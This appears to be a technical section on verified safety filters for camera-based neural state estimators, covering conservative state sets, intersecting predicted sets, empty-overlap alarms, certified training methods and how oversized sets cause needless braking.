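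Wu and colleagues use a filter with three barriers, each of which needs an allowance for the error of a linear motion model in the direction that matters for that barrier. Combining the error bounds of the individual latent components gave allowances of 0.581, 0.594 and 0.242. Measuring the error directly along each barrier's direction reduced them to 0.358, 0.160 and 0.086. The smaller values are 99.5% quantiles, so about one error in 200 exceeds them.

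Even with a good set, a filter can also ignore the links between quantities that depend on the same state. The filter that Wu and colleagues describe finds the smallest value of the barrier and the smallest value of its rate of change separately, though the two may occur at different states. This is sound but makes the filter more cautious than necessary. Because both quantities are linear functions of the latent state, the filter could minimise their weighted sum in one step with almost no extra computation.

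### Images no camera could produce

Suppose the estimated offset is a linear function of the 128 pixels, with a coefficient of +0.5 m per unit of grey value for 70 of them and −0.5 m for the other 58. If every pixel can change independently by up to 0.021, the estimate can move by 128 × 0.5 × 0.021 = 1.34 m. If a change of light brightens all the pixels by 0.021, most of the effects cancel and the estimate moves by only (70 − 58) × 0.5 × 0.021 = 0.13 m. The box of independent pixel changes gives a result about ten times as large because it includes the image in which the 70 pixels brighten while the other 58 darken, which no ordinary change of light produces.

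A perturbation set defined by a few physical parameters, such as brightness, fog density or camera angle, excludes these images. The method of Ladner and colleagues goes further and considers only images that a known marking could produce. But an attacker with access to the image stream can produce the worst pattern as easily as any other. A designer who wants protection against such an attacker has to treat every image in the box as possible, and then none of the 1.34 m is excess.

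Precise geometry also takes time. Even the fastest of Estornell and colleagues' image calculations was too slow for a control step of 0.1 s.

### One error bound for all states

The error bound e widens every state set by 2e, however sharp the image is. If the network errs by up to 0.7 m near runway crossings but by no more than 0.3 m on other stretches, a separate bound for each region narrows the set on those other stretches from 4.6 m to 3.8 m. The controller has to use the largest bound of any region that the true state could be in. The other remedies can also reduce e, because they narrow the set and a narrower set overlaps fewer regions.

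### Using the previous set

GUARDIAN's filter keeps no record of earlier state sets, so it cannot exclude states that the system had no time to reach.

In the one-dimensional system, Rober and colleagues use the motion equation

next x = x + 0.01(u + d), with d between −0.01 and 0.01

where u is the commanded speed and d the disturbance. Suppose the previous state set was [−0.70, −0.50] and the command was u = −1. The state then moved by between −0.0101 and −0.0099, so it must now be within [−0.710, −0.510]. The next observation gives an estimate of −0.95, with output bounds of −1.346 and −0.557. Since e = 0 here, these bounds are also the new state set. The true state is in both sets, so it must be in their overlap:

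[−0.710, −0.510] ∩ [−1.346, −0.557] = [−0.710, −0.557]

The overlap is 0.153 wide instead of 0.789. It also lies entirely inside the corridor, so the filter has no reason to intervene.

An accurate observation can remain useful for a long time. At an estimate of 0.95, the state set is 0.040 wide. If the system then moves left at full speed, it takes about 155 steps to reach −0.6. The disturbance widens the predicted set by 0.0002 per step, so the set is at most 0.071 wide by then. A new set built from an estimate of −0.6 would be 0.759 wide.

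Uncertainty about the aircraft's heading makes its position uncertain more quickly. If the state set contains offsets from 4.2 m to 8.8 m and headings from 0° to 10° left, and the rudder is straight, the range of offsets widens by about 0.09 m per step. This is still slow compared with a sudden change in the network's sensitivity. In the taxiing experiment, part of the state set left the safe set for 3 m, which the aircraft covers in six steps. With these headings, the predicted range would widen by only about 0.5 m over that distance. Keeping a record of the previous set might therefore have removed much of the bulge.

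GUARDIAN's safety proof also works with the overlap of the new set and the predicted set, because the proof requires a set that contains the true state and is not too large. If the new set is small enough, so is any part of it. But the prediction has to use the command that the machine actually carried out, and the disturbance limits have to be right. If the limits are too tight, the prediction can exclude the true state.

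If the bound e is statistical, it should hold throughout the run. If it has only a 99% guarantee at each separate step, the intersection of ten sets can fail to contain the true state with a probability of up to 10%.

### Invalid sets and the empty-overlap alarm

Suppose the true state is −0.60, the predicted set is [−0.710, −0.510], and the sensor error reaches 0.12 for one step, although the verifier assumes it is at most 0.1. The new set is [−0.524, 0.134]. It overlaps with the predicted set only between −0.524 and −0.510, so the controller gets a state set that is 0.014 wide and doesn't contain the true state.

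At the next step the sensor error is back within its limit, and a new set would contain the true state. The predicted set moves along with the true state but still excludes it by almost 0.076. New observations don't correct this, because the controller uses them only to remove states. If there is no disturbance, the gap shrinks by 0.0001 per step and closes after about 760 steps, or 7.6 s. If the controller keeps moving the state left in the meantime, a filter that stops the predicted set at −1 lets the true state reach about −1.07.

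A larger sensor error is easier to detect. With an error of 0.2, the new set runs from −0.235 to 0.331 and doesn't overlap with the prediction. If all the assumptions were true, both sets would contain the true state, so an empty overlap proves that at least one assumption is false. The sensor error may have exceeded ε, the estimator's error may have exceeded e, or the verifier's bounds may be unsound. The machine may also not have followed its command, the disturbance may have been stronger than assumed, or an earlier state set may have been invalid.

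The alarm does not identify the cause, so the controller can't simply drop the prediction and continue with the new set, which may be the wrong one. If the designer assumes that one of the two sets is valid, the controller can use the range that covers both, from −0.710 to 0.331. Otherwise it should switch to a backup that doesn't depend on either set.

An overlap that isn't empty doesn't prove that the true state is inside it. In this example, a positive sensor error triggers the alarm only if it exceeds about 0.124. An error between 0.1 and 0.124 leaves the true state outside the overlap without triggering the alarm, and an attacker who knows the predicted set could aim for that range. Narrowing the predicted set tends to shrink this range.

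A designer can limit how long an invalid set affects the controller by using only recent observations. For instance, the controller can store the sets from the last ten observations, predict each one forward to the present, and use their overlap. An invalid set then has no effect after ten steps, which is 0.1 s in this system instead of 7.6 s. The controller could also keep every state that is in at least nine of the ten predicted sets. The resulting set is valid as long as no more than one of the ten is invalid. Both methods give larger sets than using all past observations and require up to ten predictions per step.

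### Training the network for tight bounds

The remedies so far leave the network unchanged, but a designer can also train it to have narrower output bounds. In interval-based training, which Gowal and colleagues helped to establish, the training program runs interval propagation on a box around each training image and adds the largest loss within the resulting bounds to the ordinary loss. Suppose the true offset is 6 m and the bounds are 4.9 m and 8.1 m. The largest squared error is 2.1² = 4.41, at the upper limit, so the program changes the weights to lower that limit. When the lower limit gives the larger error, the program raises that limit instead.

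According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods of this kind rely on interval propagation. Interval bounds are the loosest, but they take little computation, and training can produce a network for which they are tight. The choice of network is more restricted, though. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, notes that methods based on interval or linear bounds have only recently begun to handle activation functions other than ReLU.

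Loose bounds can also do harm during training. If interval propagation gives a range of 50 m when the network's real range is 3 m, training mostly reduces the overestimate, which may make the network less accurate. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, call this over-regularisation. One remedy is to train on smaller boxes than the verifier will later use. This has produced some of the best results for classifiers, but verifying those networks requires branch and bound, which may be too slow for a control loop.

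Interval-based training derives one gradient from the worst output. Koller and colleagues instead enclose the network's outputs in a zonotope and use a separate gradient for each output in it. Part of each gradient points towards the zonotope's centre, so this *set-based training* shrinks the whole set at once. The loss depends on both the position and the size of the set, because a penalty on size alone would favour a network that returns the same estimate for every image. On image classifiers, they report performance competitive with other robust training methods, and fast algorithms can verify the resulting networks without splitting.

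*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) applies set-based training to networks with a single numerical output. The output must be positive on all unsafe states, non-positive on all starting states, and falling over time wherever it is zero. The loss measures how far the computed bounds are from meeting these conditions, so a loss of zero proves that the system is safe.

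A similar loss could work for a state estimator. For each small cell of true states, it would penalise output bounds that extend more than 0.7 m from any state in the cell. A loss of zero for every cell would prove that e is at most 0.7 m. This would require a model of the images from each cell, as in Yang and Rinard's method.

### What tight bounds cost in accuracy

Most studies of this loss of accuracy concern classifiers, which only have to keep one score above the others. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, measured it for regression, where the network has to return an accurate number. He trained networks to imitate three mathematical functions of two variables and added a penalty on the total width of the interval bounds of all hidden neurons. The table shows the mean squared error on test data relative to training without the penalty, averaged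 over the three functions. The last two columns are for one of these functions and a network with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. In those columns, the relaxation gap is the average difference between the relaxed and the exact result.

| Weight of the penalty | Error, 2 hidden layers | Error, 3 hidden layers | Error, 5 hidden layers | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
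| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 125.0 | 350.81 |
| 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 79.2 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.75 | 51.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 4.77 | 11.04 | 28.8 | 0.01 |

The weakest penalty removed almost all of the relaxation gap and also reduced the error. Tsay suggests that a mild penalty may help the network generalise, but he doesn't claim this as a general result. The strongest penalty hardly reduced the gap any further and greatly increased the error. Training with the penalty took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights were less effective. The weakest squared-weight penalty he tried increased the error by a factor of 1.9 to 12, depending on the number of layers.

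Tsay wanted to speed up exact optimisation, and his networks are much easier to bound than a camera network. They have two inputs instead of 128, and he bounds them over the whole input range instead of a small box around each input. He also reports average errors, whereas e depends on the largest error.

Such training narrows the state set only if the distance between the output bounds shrinks by more than twice the increase in e. If the largest error grows in proportion to the square root of the mean squared error, multiplying the mean squared error by 3.15 would raise e from 0.7 m to 1.24 m, and the distance between the bounds would have to shrink by more than 1.08 m. Multiplying it by 11.04 would raise e to 2.33 m, and the state set would then be wider than before even if the output bounds, originally 3.2 m apart, shrank to a single point.

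Wu and colleagues train their encoder with a similar penalty, the sum of the squared lengths of the latent zonotope's generators. The training loss also has separate terms for reconstructing the state and predicting its motion.

### How oversized sets affect behaviour

An oversized set often has no effect. If the aircraft is on the centreline and roughly parallel to it, even a set that extends 5 m to either side contains no state near the edge. When the aircraft is further out, a larger set makes the filter restrict outward steering earlier. With headings of up to 5° either way, the filter has to start restricting it when the centre of the set is about 7.6 m from the centreline if the set extends 2.3 m to either side, and about 5.9 m if it extends 4 m.

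In simulation, where the true state is known, a designer can count the needless interventions, those where the original command would have been safe in the true state. Not all of them result from conservatism, because the controller also has to allow for other states that actually fit the observation. To find how many do, the designer would have to repeat the simulation with the smallest valid sets and count the interventions that disappear.

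Less conservative calculations can allow a safety filter to reject fewer commands. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) compares a new method of certifying such a filter with a standard conformal method, using a simulated vehicle that meets a pedestrian. The new method certified a much more permissive filter, which rejected fewer commands in operation.

Some controllers fail when the set is too large. In the one-dimensional example, the measurement-robust barrier filter finds no command at an estimate of 0 with ε = 0.2. If the previous estimate had been 0.95, a record of earlier sets would have kept the state set to a width of about 0.11. A filter that used the centre of this set as its estimate would have to allow for an error of only about 0.05 and could find a command.

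If the state set is larger than necessary, a backup controller can stop the aircraft when it doesn't need to. With headings of up to 10°, the monitor described earlier has to brake when the largest offset in the set exceeds about 7.7 m. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline and the set extends 2.3 m to either side, so its largest offset is 7.3 m. If the next image falls in a gap between dashes and the set grows to 3.5 m on either side, the largest offset becomes 8.5 m and the aircraft brakes, although it is still 5 m from the edge. Stopping on a runway is dangerous if another aircraft is about to land.

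Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis can restrict a system's operation even when real conditions are mostly harmless. Repeated stops for no visible reason would also give an operator a motive to reduce ε or switch off the filter. A smaller ε would cause fewer stops, but the guarantee would no longer cover the disturbances the designer chose the original value to handle.
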